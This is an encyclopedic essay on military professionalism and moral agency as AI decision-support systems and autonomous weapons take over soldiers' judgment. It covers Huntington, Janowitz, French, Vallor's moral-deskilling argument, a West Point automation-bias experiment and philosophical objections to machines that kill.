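# Military professionalism and moral agency when AI substitutes for soldiers' judgment

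## Military professionalism and the soldier's moral judgment

Military professionalism is the idea that members of an armed force practice a profession, much as doctors and lawyers do. A profession here means an occupation with expert knowledge, a duty to serve society and a corporate body that sets its own standards. Society grants a profession a jurisdiction, an area of work in which it accepts the profession's judgment as authoritative. For armed forces, that area is the use of force. Soldiers also take on what military writers call unlimited liability, the willingness to risk their own lives and take others'. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, describes an exchange in which soldiers accept this liability and society gives them autonomy, esteem and trust for as long as they keep their standards high.

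Artificial intelligence (AI) now takes over parts of the judgment on which that exchange depends. Decision-support systems analyze data and recommend targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics argue that soldiers who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them, that a machine cannot hold back as a person can, and that nobody will properly answer for the harm machines cause by mistake. How serious these criticisms are depends on what soldiers' judgment amounted to before AI, and the founders of the theory disagreed about that.

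### Huntington's officer

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington addressed the old problem that an army strong enough to defend a state is also strong enough to take it over. The United States had kept its army small between wars, but the Cold War ended that habit. Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, reconstructs Huntington's solution, in which professional knowledge would enable officers to defend the country and professional virtue would stop them from turning on it. Huntington called this arrangement objective civilian control. Civilians choose the ends, and officers run military affairs and stay out of politics.

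In this theory, three traits make the officer a professional: expertise, responsibility and corporateness. Huntington, borrowing from the political scientist Harold Lasswell, defined the officer's expertise as the "management of violence," which includes organizing, equipping and training a force, planning its activities and directing its operations. Responsibility means that the officer may use this dangerous skill only for society's purposes. Corporateness means that the officer corps is a body that regulates itself. Huntington wanted that body to have its own culture, and Mitchell (2025), in *The American Military Officer After Liberalism*, recalls Huntington's praise of the military academy at West Point as "a bit of Sparta in the midst of Babylon."

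This definition excludes most people in uniform. Huntington thought a company commander's work of managing violence required the knowledge and responsibility of a profession, but a rifleman's work of carrying it out did not. He did describe career enlisted men as members of a professional army, as Citizendium's *The Soldier and the State* notes, but only in the looser sense of people who do a job for a living. The definition also excludes military surgeons, because their profession is medicine. It partly reflects the force Huntington was writing about, which relied on conscription and had many young men passing through its ranks.

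Even officers get less room for judgment than the word "professional" suggests. Huntington ranked loyalty and obedience as the highest military virtues. A soldier who receives a legal order from an authorized superior, he wrote, "does not substitute his own views; he obeys instantly." He did allow exceptions, and they are narrow:

- **Competence.** An officer may disobey an order that is "militarily absurd" by professional standards, provided it has no political implications. Huntington's example was Hitler deciding whether battalions in combat should advance or retreat. Orders of any importance rarely lack political implications, so the exception covers very little.
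- **Law.** The duty of instant obedience attaches to legal orders only.
- **Morality.** Huntington separated the soldier, who owes obedience, from the man, who may owe disobedience. He expected the soldier to prevail in all but extreme cases.

Hitler's generals were the extreme case. Huntington thought most of them simply wanted to follow the proper professional course but could not, because their duty to obey the state's leaders clashed with their duty to keep the state secure. He told the story of one German officer who escaped this dilemma by walking into Polish machine-gun fire. Cohn, Margulies and Robinson retold the story in War on the Rocks in 2019, and think Huntington embellished it. His verdict on the officers who joined the resistance is more awkward. He admired their ideals but held that they had stepped outside their profession, since questions of war and peace were not theirs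 to decide.

Atkinson objects that other professions do not work this way. A lawyer owes loyalty to a client but also has a duty not to help the client cheat someone else. If officers have a similar duty to protect the public, then refusing a murderous order is part of their job, whereas Huntington could see it only as an act of private conscience. This seems right as an account of professions in general, but officers who may judge their government's purposes are harder for that government to control, and Huntington built his theory to secure that control.

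### Criticism from within armies

Serving officers have raised similar objections. In *Breaking Ranks*, written while he was a US Marine officer, Milburn (2010) argued that an officer must disobey even a legal order if it is likely to harm the nation, the military or subordinates and its benefits do not clearly outweigh that harm. He noted that US officers swear to support and defend the Constitution but, unlike enlisted personnel, do not promise to obey their superiors. He also surveyed 20 senior officers at the Marine Corps War College, and all of them could name circumstances in which they would disobey a lawful order. Because the sample was small and the question hypothetical, the survey is better evidence of how officers see themselves than of what they would do. General Richard Myers and the historian Richard Kohn had already given the traditional reply, that people can differ about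 what is moral.

Milburn limited the profession to officers. Beavis's *Huntington is not enough* (2026), published by the Australian Army's research centre, argues against that limit. Western armies now consist largely of long-serving volunteers, and an enlisted soldier can match an officer in commitment, skill and often formal education. The Australian Defence Force accordingly counts everyone who serves, full-time or part-time, as a member of the profession of arms, and defines their expertise as the "ethical application and exercise of lethal force." Its army still made Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* mandatory reading for majors and senior warrant officers in 2025, even though the then Chief of Army, Simon Stuart, had described Huntington and the British general John Hackett as "products of their time, not prophets."

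The wider boundary matters for automation. If a private belongs to a profession whose expertise is the ethical use of force, then deciding to pull a trigger is a professional judgment, and a machine that makes that decision takes over some of the profession's jurisdiction. Under Huntington's definition, this would not count as a loss to the profession.

### Janowitz and the constabulary force

The sociologist Morris Janowitz answered Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). Like Huntington, he called the officer an expert in "the organized use of violence," but he saw the profession changing. He described three types of officer: the heroic leader, who carries on the fighting tradition; the manager, who runs war as a rational enterprise; and the technologist, who supplies technical knowledge. Managers were gaining influence. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chore or Challenge* (1964) complained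 that cost studies and economic analyses were blurring the line between the manager and the leader who commands men in combat. Six decades later, Mitchell makes much the same complaint about officers whose worth lies in their ability to optimize processes.

Managerial and technical work is also the easiest for software to take over. Huntington (1963), in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession*, observed that technology had made the management of violence "increasingly skilled, complex, and difficult," which suggests that better weapons require better officers. That might no longer hold if a program drafts plans and ranks targets, because the program would supply some of the added skill.

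Janowitz also proposed a different purpose for the armed forces. He thought they should become a constabulary force, a term taken from policing, that would always be ready to act, be committed to the minimum use of force, and seek workable international relations more than victory. Part of such a force's task is restraint, which means holding back from force that one could use, whether because rules require it or out of mercy. Janowitz did not trust military values alone to produce restraint. As Atkinson summarizes the disagreement, Huntington wanted officers to hold to a distinct military ethic, while Janowitz thought that an army that did not add civilian values to its own would threaten those civilian values and defend the country less well. Officers have mostly preferred Huntington. *Janowitz and Huntington*, a reply in *Armed Forces & Society*, reports the charge by Suzanne Nielsen and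 Hugh Liebert that this neglect of Janowitz has harmed national policy.

### The warrior ethos

Both books are about officers, but the warrior ethos applies to anyone who fights. It is the ideal of courage, loyalty, honor and self-sacrifice by which fighters judge themselves and one another. Its best-known philosophical defender is Shannon French, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy and wrote *The Code of the Warrior*. The book's final chapter, "The Warrior's Code Today" (French 2023), argues that a code exists to restrain warriors, which benefits them as much as everyone else. The code sets limits that hold however the enemy behaves, and a fighter who crosses them becomes a murderer. The limits also protect the fighter from moral injury, the lasting psychological and moral harm that comes from doing, or failing to prevent, what one believes is wrong.

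French's evidence consists of stories. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw US soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in 1968, landed, and ordered his crew to take up firing positions against the soldiers so that survivors could escape. He later said that one of the murdered children reminded him of his own son. A veteran of the Pacific war told French about a pilot in his squadron who broke formation to strafe civilians at a Tokyo train station. Nobody in the squadron would speak to the pilot afterwards. The stories show that character can restrain people when orders do not, or when orders require the opposite, but not how often it does. The loyalty that made the squadron ashamed of its pilot could have led another unit to cover for him.

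The US Army wrote its own version into the Soldier's Creed, adopted in 2003. Soldiers who recite the creed call themselves both warriors and professionals. Four promises at its center make up the official "Warrior Ethos": to place the mission first, never to accept defeat, never to quit and never to leave a fallen comrade. These promises concern resolve and comradeship but set no limits on force, and French considers such limits the essential element of a code.

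Critics of this language object that "warrior" and "soldier" name different ideals. A warrior fights for personal honor and belongs to a separate class, while a soldier serves a state, fights as part of a unit and stops when told to. French's own examples include both. The Viking king Volsung may not run from a deceitful opponent even to regroup, while the Roman legionary is disgraced if he breaks formation. An officer today who refused to order a withdrawal because he followed Volsung's code would be unfit for command.

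French responds to a related worry, that the old traditions breed "Rambo-like brutes," by arguing that American warriors should revive only what fits the Constitution they have sworn to defend. That is a fair answer, but it concedes much to the critics. The Constitution and the laws of war now determine which parts of the traditions to keep, and the resulting ideal looks a lot like a conscientious soldier. Still, French's account gives the person holding the weapon a reason to refrain when no superior is watching, which Huntington's does not.

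### Where moral agency lies

Moral agency is the capacity to recognize moral reasons, to act or refrain because of them, and to answer for the choice. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* takes the standard military view that only humans have it. The traditions disagree about which humans exercise this capacity and where in an army they do so.

For Huntington, officers exercise moral judgment mainly through their expertise, within limits that statesmen set. Janowitz places more of it in the institution, through a shared commitment to minimum force and the army's ties to civilian society. French places it in the individual fighter's character. Law and history weigh against excluding ordinary soldiers altogether. Shanks Kaurin (2017) points out in *Professional Disobedience*, published in The Strategy Bridge, that since the Nuremberg trials and My Lai, armies have expected their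 members to refuse manifestly illegal or immoral orders, so obedience cannot be an unconditional virtue. To meet that expectation, soldiers must be able to recognize such orders.

In a hypothetical case, a soldier is guarding a road checkpoint at dusk when a car comes around a bend, passes the warning sign and does not slow down. Her instructions are to wave a light, then fire a warning shot, then shoot at the engine and only then at the driver. She has perhaps ten seconds. She has to see that there is one car, moving fast, with two shapes in the front seats. She then has to work out what this means, since the driver may be a bomber, may have missed the sign or may be rushing someone to a hospital. She also has to decide how much danger she and her comrades should accept to give the driver two more seconds. Whether or not she fires, someone can later ask her to explain her decision.

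Huntington would look for professional judgment in the officer who placed the checkpoint and wrote the instructions, while French would look at the soldier. Janowitz would notice that the order of the steps lets a frightened person follow the institution's preference for minimum force.

### Three degrees of substitution

At the lowest degree of automation in this scene, a system only recommends. A camera feeds software that estimates the car's speed, compares its approach with records of past attacks and puts a red frame around it on a screen, with the advice to fire. The soldier is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each attack. The machine does nearly all of the seeing and much of the interpreting. Less obviously, it also does part of the weighing, because somebody chose in advance the score that triggers the red frame, and a low threshold shifts danger from soldiers to drivers.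 The soldier can still disagree, but only if she knows something about the car that did not come from the screen.

Australian artillery is a working example of this arrangement. Gunners accept firing data from a computer, and a person then checks it independently against maps and safety traces before anyone fires. The check works because the calculation has a right answer that a second person can find by another method. Judging whether a stranger in a car means harm is not a calculation of this kind, and a soldier with ten seconds to decide has little time to check the judgment another way.

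At the next degree, the system acts unless someone vetoes it. A mounted gun tracks the car and will fire in four seconds unless the soldier presses a button. She is now a human on the loop, a person who supervises and can only veto. When the decision to fire was hers, the driver was protected if she was in doubt, because she would not shoot. Now the gun fires unless she finds a reason to stop it within a period that somebody else fixed. Warships already carry guns such as the Phalanx, which detect and intercept incoming missiles at machine speed, with minimal human input and within limits that people authorize beforehand. Their targets are objects, which are not owed the benefit of the doubt.

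At the highest degree the system acts alone, and there may be no soldier at the checkpoint. The machine makes every judgment about this particular car, while people make only general decisions: where to put the gun, when to switch it on, and what speed and distance count as a threat. A commander may make these decisions days in advance, without considering the driver on the way to the hospital. This is still the management of violence under Huntington's definition, so the officer's profession has lost little. French compares such weapons to land mines and objects to them because they take the human out of the decision. She is also wary of technology well short of full autonomy if it makes moral judgment harder to exercise. She reports that the best commander one of her Navy colleagues ever had ended every mission briefing with "unless it doesn't look right," which gave each pilot permission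 to call off an attack based on what he saw when he got there.

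## Moral skill and whether automation erodes it

Permission to call off an attack when something "doesn't look right" is useful only to a pilot who can see that something is wrong. Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that soldiers gain this ability by making decisions about force themselves, and that they may lose it if machines make those decisions for them. She calls this danger moral deskilling.

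### Vallor's argument

The philosopher Vallor starts from Aristotle's idea of a virtue as a settled state of character that reliably leads a person to act well. Nobody is born with a virtue. People become honest by telling the truth many times, at first by imitating someone who is already honest, and eventually they learn whom to tell, when and how much. Moral skill is this know-how, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Someone can have the skill without the virtue if they use it unreliably or for the wrong reasons. But a soldier who sincerely wants to do right will often fail without the skill.

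Applied to armies, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Military virtues such as courage, honor and compassion require moral skill in the use of force.
2. People acquire this skill only by making such decisions repeatedly and learning from the results.
3. Automated systems take over the decisions, so soldiers no longer get the practice.
4. Soldiers therefore lose the skill, and without it they cannot have the virtues.
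5. Society recognizes soldiers as professionals because it expects these virtues of them, so their professional standing is at risk too.

The last step rests on Vallor's view of military virtue as a kind of contract between fighters and the society they serve. She argues that this virtue separates soldiers from mercenaries and criminals and allows civilians to welcome them home. She contrasts American veterans of the Second World War, who came home to parades, with Vietnam veterans, who met indifference or hostility. The comparison is loose, since the two wars differed in many ways besides how virtuous the soldiers seemed.

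Vallor thinks losing moral skill would matter even if machines killed fewer civilians than people do. She accepts, for the sake of argument, the roboticist Ron Arkin's claim that robots free of anger, fear and bias will one day make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She grants that any moral assessment would have to count the lives saved. But she compares moral skill to handicraft, and says it would be sad if no human being could make a beautiful object, even if machines made all the ones we wanted. The comparison is weak support on its own, because few people would accept extra civilian deaths to keep soldiers in practice. A more practical reason to want the skill is that someone has to notice when the machine is wrong.

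### Supervisors who never learned the work

Vallor doubts that armies' usual answer to worries about automation, a promise to keep a person in charge, is worth much in the long run. She imagines a system that defends government networks and asks a human supervisor to approve each counterattack. To overrule the system competently, the supervisor must know what a proportionate counterattack looks like. People learn this by making such decisions and having experts correct them, so nobody gets that training once machines routinely make the decisions.

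If she is right, the damage would appear late. The first supervisors would still have the skills they learned when they made the decisions themselves, and only their successors would lack those skills. Good performance by today's officers is therefore weak evidence against her.

People also learn less from supervising than from deciding. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second to use a veto, or may be watching dozens or hundreds of drones at once. Vallor suspects that such a person would have less discretion than an air traffic controller. Decision-support systems raise the same problem for slower decisions. She describes an algorithm, developed by West Point researchers with US Army funding, that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. Officers who relied on such rankings, and on similar advice about whether to kill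 or capture, might end up as technicians who pass results down the chain of command. They could still manage violence, as Huntington's definition of expertise requires, without exercising much moral skill.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that if only people with experience of war can judge how soldiers use force, then civilians have no standing to oversee an army, and the US Congress is as unqualified as Vallor's supervisor. This is a good objection to the idea that outsiders cannot judge military conduct at all. It is weaker against Vallor's narrower point, because a legislature reviews policies over months with expert help, while the supervisor has to assess one attack in seconds.

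### How much practice soldiers ever had

Most soldiers already get little of the practice that automation could remove. Hovd points out that the average modern soldier sees too little combat to form a habit of any kind. He quotes a later paper in which Vallor wrote that the military virtues can be acquired only in war, not in a classroom "or even in a simulator." On that view, an army that had been at peace for 20 years would have almost no virtuous soldiers below its senior ranks, with or without AI.

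Hovd concludes that soldiers must bring most of their moral skill with them into the military. His example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who protected villagers at My Lai and whom Vallor also admires. Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued discipline and denounced the racism around them. He had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal church. Hovd thinks a man with this background could also supervise autonomous weapons well. He sees military courage as ordinary courage in a particular setting, where recruits must learn to apply the character they already have.

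This shows that military virtue can be learned outside war, but good character still doesn't replace experience. A decent person at the checkpoint at dusk may care deeply about the driver's life and still not know how a frightened driver behaves. Soldiers learn that through experience, which they don't get when a machine interprets the driver's behavior for them.

A related objection is that combat leaves no time for moral reflection. Vallor replies that virtue lets a person see the right course quickly, without working through principles. She concedes that many commanders lack this ability, but fears that nobody in the chain of command will have it, in which case even sound rules of engagement will fail because no one can apply them well. An army might therefore avoid this failure by preserving moral skill in a fairly small number of people in the right positions.

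### Whether "deskilling" is the right word

The term "deskilling" comes from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how factory owners used automation and new management methods to make craftsmen's knowledge redundant. Vallor acknowledges that sociologists later used the term less, because computers seemed to give workers new skills about as often as they removed old ones. She says that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question. In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2023), Guha and Galliott take the concern seriously but doubt that deskilling is the right concept for it. They also object that participants in the debate confuse the warrior with the soldier and rely on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

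Hovd adds that Braverman was mainly writing about power. Craftsmen lost control of production to managers and engineers, even as the factory's total knowledge grew. Something similar may be happening in armies. Vallor quotes a 2009 US Air Force plan that expected the skills for preparing and performing combat operations to move from the field to "technology development offices." If moral decisions move with them, soldiers lose part of their jurisdiction even if no one's character gets worse. Vallor considers whether the engineers could acquire the moral skill instead, but she cannot see what practice would give it to them, since reading about ethics and law is not enough.

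Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the diagnosis of moral de-skilling. He argues that a drone pilot in Arizona doesn't need physical courage, but is also less likely to have their judgment distorted by pain, fear and anger. The cameras show the target's face, which may make killing harder. Pilots also become more prudent as they make many decisions over time, so Biggar considers them "differently skilled, not de-skilled." Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, similarly cite the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine as proof that martial virtues still guide people who fight at a distance.

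Both replies concern distance more than automation. Biggar's pilot gains prudence because the pilot still decides, and Biggar expects a fully autonomous weapon to act imprudently. A pilot's safety also does not guarantee good judgment. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) discusses American "signature strikes," in which drone crews attacked people because their behavior matched a pattern associated with terrorism, often without knowing their names. Several people usually watched the video from different places, which should have helped them catch mistakes, yet US forces still hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings.

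Güneysu defends Vallor against the charge of speculation by pointing to deskilling that researchers have documented in other occupations, such as nursing. He thinks the same will naturally happen in armies. The inference is plausible for technical skills, which most of the civilian evidence concerns, but a nurse who can no longer work without a monitor has not necessarily become worse at recognizing when something is morally wrong.

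### Skill that goes unused

Moral skill can also fail without disappearing. Güneysu borrows an account of massacres by the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three conditions that weaken restraint:

- Authorization relieves people of the sense that they have a choice to make.
- Routinization turns killing into a series of small technical tasks.
- Dehumanization strips the victims of their individual identities.

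Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to produce all three. After a run of successes, soldiers will treat the machine as a seasoned veteran and its suggestions as orders. Checking its work will seem redundant, and they will encounter the dead as numbers. Schwarz (2021), in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, describes another way this could happen, in which people who work through digital interfaces come to reason about ethics in the machine's terms of speed and optimization. In both accounts, soldiers may at first retain what they know about ethics but stop asking moral questions because the work no longer seems to require it.

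Vallor notes that armies can erode soldiers' moral skill without AI, by using legalistic templates and decision trees, and thinks automation would make this existing weakness worse.

The evidence gives little support to Güneysu's claim that there are early signs of deskilling in Gaza. He points to Israeli soldiers who ridiculed the dead and the bereaved during a war in which their army used AI to generate targets. But soldiers who mock the dead are not leaving a decision to a machine, and Güneysu himself lists other causes, including the imbalance of power between the two sides and the army's established rules and culture. He admits that researchers have not yet established how much of the dehumanization is due to AI.

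He also relies on a report that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target the Lavender system proposed. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect, and they attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels commanders accepted. If they are right, the important moral decision was a policy senior officers set.

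### Skill in the institution

Hovd would look for deskilling among senior officers. He argues that professional virtue depends on the institution in which a person acts, because its roles, rules and tools determine what the person's actions amount to. He compares this to basketball, where the professional league widened the lane near the basket in 1951 and again in 1964, reducing the advantage of very tall players even though the players themselves had not changed. Similarly, a new weapon can make soldiers' old judgment inadequate without changing their character.

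Hovd's main example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes by arguing that the technology itself was lawful and that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. But drones reduced the money, people and political risk each strike required, so the United States could carry out many more. Hovd argues that the number of strikes changed the moral question. Whole communities now lived beneath armed aircraft, and an official who assessed strikes one at a time would never ask whether that burden was proportionate. Autonomous weapons could increase the scale much further because they do not need a pilot for each aircraft.

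Hovd is therefore not very worried about moral knowledge moving from individual soldiers into procedures and design, as long as the institution keeps it. Vallor would count that move as a loss in itself. Hovd's account explains failures that no drone pilot could have prevented, though "deskilling" is an odd name for them, since leaders who face a new scale of killing may never have had the skill they need. The account also doesn't remove the need for individual judgment, because a procedure that limits strikes in a district works only if someone can recognize a case its designers did not anticipate.

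### How cadets handled wrong advice

Much of this dispute depends on whether people who receive a machine's advice still think for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not accept the identification.

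They measured both tendencies in a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians aged 25 or under, with some university education, from a nine-country survey in 2022. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

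In the study, automation bias meant switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and algorithm aversion meant not switching to a correct one. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Trials included | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
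| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | Only those in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | All easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they are calculated from different totals. The lower pair is based on 20 errors in 516 cadet trials and 143 in 1,592 civilian trials, but these totals include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The higher pair is based only on the 870 trials with wrong advice, and is adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. Leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles both rates. The higher pair is the better guide to how often people will follow wrong advice from an AI. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians.

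Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the civilians were worse at the task. They averaged 52% in the practice rounds, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets averaged 77%, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds measure ability only roughly.

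Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the description is honest. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also shows that an assurance of testing can sway even careful people.

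The nearly equal rates of algorithm aversion suggest that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The measure is crude because it appears to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. About half of the advice was correct, so the figures, taken literally, would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers caution that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

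The experiment has other limits:

- The two surveys took place three years apart, while AI was becoming more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of AI.
- The cadets were students who had volunteered for a short survey, not serving officers responsible for lives.
- The AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with machines that are consistently accurate, so a better system might produce more deference.
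- The task was perceptual and had a correct answer. It required no moral judgment.

The results are therefore encouraging about one cause of empty supervision, but they do not test Vallor's prediction. To test it, researchers would have to follow operators for years and see whether those who delegated most became worse at recognizing moral problems.

### Keeping the skill

Vallor thinks armies can have both automation and virtue. She would limit automation to tasks in which human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leave real decisions to soldiers elsewhere. AI could also improve their moral skill by pointing out morally important features of the battlefield, or by showing soldiers how their habits compare with the standards of their profession. At the checkpoint, such a system might alert the soldier that the road leads to a hospital and let her decide whether to fire.

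How much training can help is harder to settle. Vallor doubts that simulators have the "situational richness and moral gravity" that build real virtue. If Hovd is right that recruits arrive with most of their moral character, exercises need only show them how to apply it. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence in Military Education* places much of the value of exercises in the discussion afterwards, when trainees must give their reasons and face the compromises they made. It therefore favors AI that adds demanding practice and reflection, and opposes AI that replaces them with "compliance signals." Vallor's feedback system could fail in this way if soldiers learned to improve their scores without thinking about the conduct being scored.

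Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, would protect moral skill by making delegation rare. They write about opaque systems, whose path from input to output nobody can follow. They argue that a commander can still get to know such a system by learning the signs that it is near its limits, much as a handler gets to know an animal. They treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and stress use up. The commander should leave an opaque system switched off unless she expects to run out of judgment before she has made all her critical decisions. If she delegates and still has judgment to spare at the end of the day, she has delegated too much. Delegation might be justified if, for example, the enemy opens a second front and she needs a machine to intercept missiles so that she can concentrate on everything else.

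The rule would keep people in practice, but it is hard to follow because nobody can measure how much judgment they have left, and exhausted people are poor judges of their own exhaustion. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by expecting superiors to take the decision away from subordinates who cannot make it well. The rule also works only if a commander can safely leave a fast system off while the enemy uses one.

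Wood and Rebera concede that they have no sure remedy for a narrower kind of deskilling, in which commanders under pressure always hand the same task to AI first. Commanders will tend to choose the task that frees up the most judgment for other work, so the skill that fades may be the one that required the most judgment.

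## Moral agency and restraint in the decision to kill

Some philosophers would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never broke the law and the army using them preserved its soldiers' moral skill, because no human being would decide to kill the particular person who died. They disagree about what a human decision adds. It might be the freedom to hold back, the right reasons for killing, or recognition of the enemy as an equal.

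### The power to refrain

In the First World War, the British officer Robert Graves was sniping from a concealed position when he saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man and did not fire. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell spared an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The philosopher Michael Walzer discussed these accounts in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and the term "naked soldier" now refers to any enemy caught off guard whom a soldier may lawfully shoot but spares. Walzer accepted that killing these men would have broken no rule of war, but the soldiers held back because they had briefly seen the enemy as a fellow human being.

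The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, bases his argument on a soldier's ability to refuse to kill. A soldier ordered to kill can still decline at the last moment, but an autonomous weapon that has selected a person will carry out its programming. The decision to send it was made earlier, perhaps by days, and nobody is there to revise that decision if, for example, the enemy turns out to be taking a bath. Leveringhaus argues that killing someone can be permissible and still be worse than sparing him, especially in war, where people often die only because they were in the wrong place. He does not claim that enemy combatants have a right to mercy.

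Long-range weapons weaken the contrast between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. NATO pilots over Kosovo dropped their bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates they had been given, without seeing the people below. Leveringhaus replies that each pilot still had to decide whether to press the button. He concedes that a supervisor with almost no time to veto an attack has little more agency than someone who is absent, and that many accepted weapons are therefore more troubling than people assume.

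Engineers could program a weapon to hold its fire in some cases, such as when a target is unclothed. But they would also have to anticipate the man losing his trousers, and mercy often arises in situations that nobody has listed. A weapon might also refuse unlawful orders. One objection, raised in a 2026 discussion of this idea from the University of Southern Denmark, is that a person whom a machine stops from breaking the law has not chosen to follow it. The person giving the order loses agency, but the refusal could still save civilians' lives.

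A soldier who can choose to do less than ordered can also choose to do worse. Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant, left his base in Afghanistan without permission and murdered villagers. Graves's mercy did not save the German, because Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man.

Nobody knows how often soldiers spare an enemy out of mercy. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have questioned how the interviewer, S. L. A. Marshall, arrived at his figures. Soldiers may also fail to fire because they are frightened or cannot see a target.

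Leveringhaus thinks that replacing human agency is a real loss, and that anyone who proposes it must show large humanitarian gains. If autonomous weapons did save many lives, his argument would not forbid them.

### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that even a machine that made no mistakes could not kill for the right reasons. On the usual philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which the three philosophers think machines lack. They compare the machine to a sociopath who follows every law of war but cares nothing about the people he kills. They also imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group but attacks only lawful targets. Most people would not want either man in their army.

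Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that this objection can also support using autonomous weapons. A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so it will never kill out of hatred or for pleasure. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern for motives would favor replacing them with machines.

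It is also unclear whose reasons should count. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen argues that these weapons extend the agency of the people who design and use them, and are not themselves agents in need of moral judgment. On this view, a commander can launch an autonomous weapon for good reasons, just as she can fire artillery for good reasons, and the weapon needs no motives of its own. This argument is convincing when she sends the weapon against a position she has examined, but less so when the weapon spends a week selecting targets from among people she has never considered.

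Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept the awkward implication that a land mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the discriminating mine selects its targets. They add that the mine's benefits could outweigh this objection, and they say the same of autonomous weapons that behave much better than soldiers. A good enough safety record could therefore outweigh their objection to these weapons, as it could Leveringhaus's.

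### Recognition by a moral equal

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for the wrong in the relationship between enemies. They begin with the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war may attack one another, whichever side has the better cause. Their argument has five steps:

1. People ordinarily have a right that others not attack them.
2. By enlisting, soldiers give up part of this right to enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war, and receive the same permission in return.
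3. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties, who understands the value of human life and can judge when to hold back.
4. A machine cannot understand this value, because it has no projects of its own and no death to fear.
5. Soldiers have therefore given machines no permission to kill them. An officer cannot pass on his own permission, just as an accountant may not send a client's private papers to another firm.

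An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs even enemy soldiers whom he could lawfully have shot himself. The attacker must be capable of moral understanding but need not exercise it. A submarine officer who launches a missile at people he will never see can still grasp what he is doing. Requiring only the capacity avoids the problem of bad motives, but it strangely permits a soldier to kill an enemy whose life he never considers, while forbidding a machine that reliably recognizes surrender from killing him.

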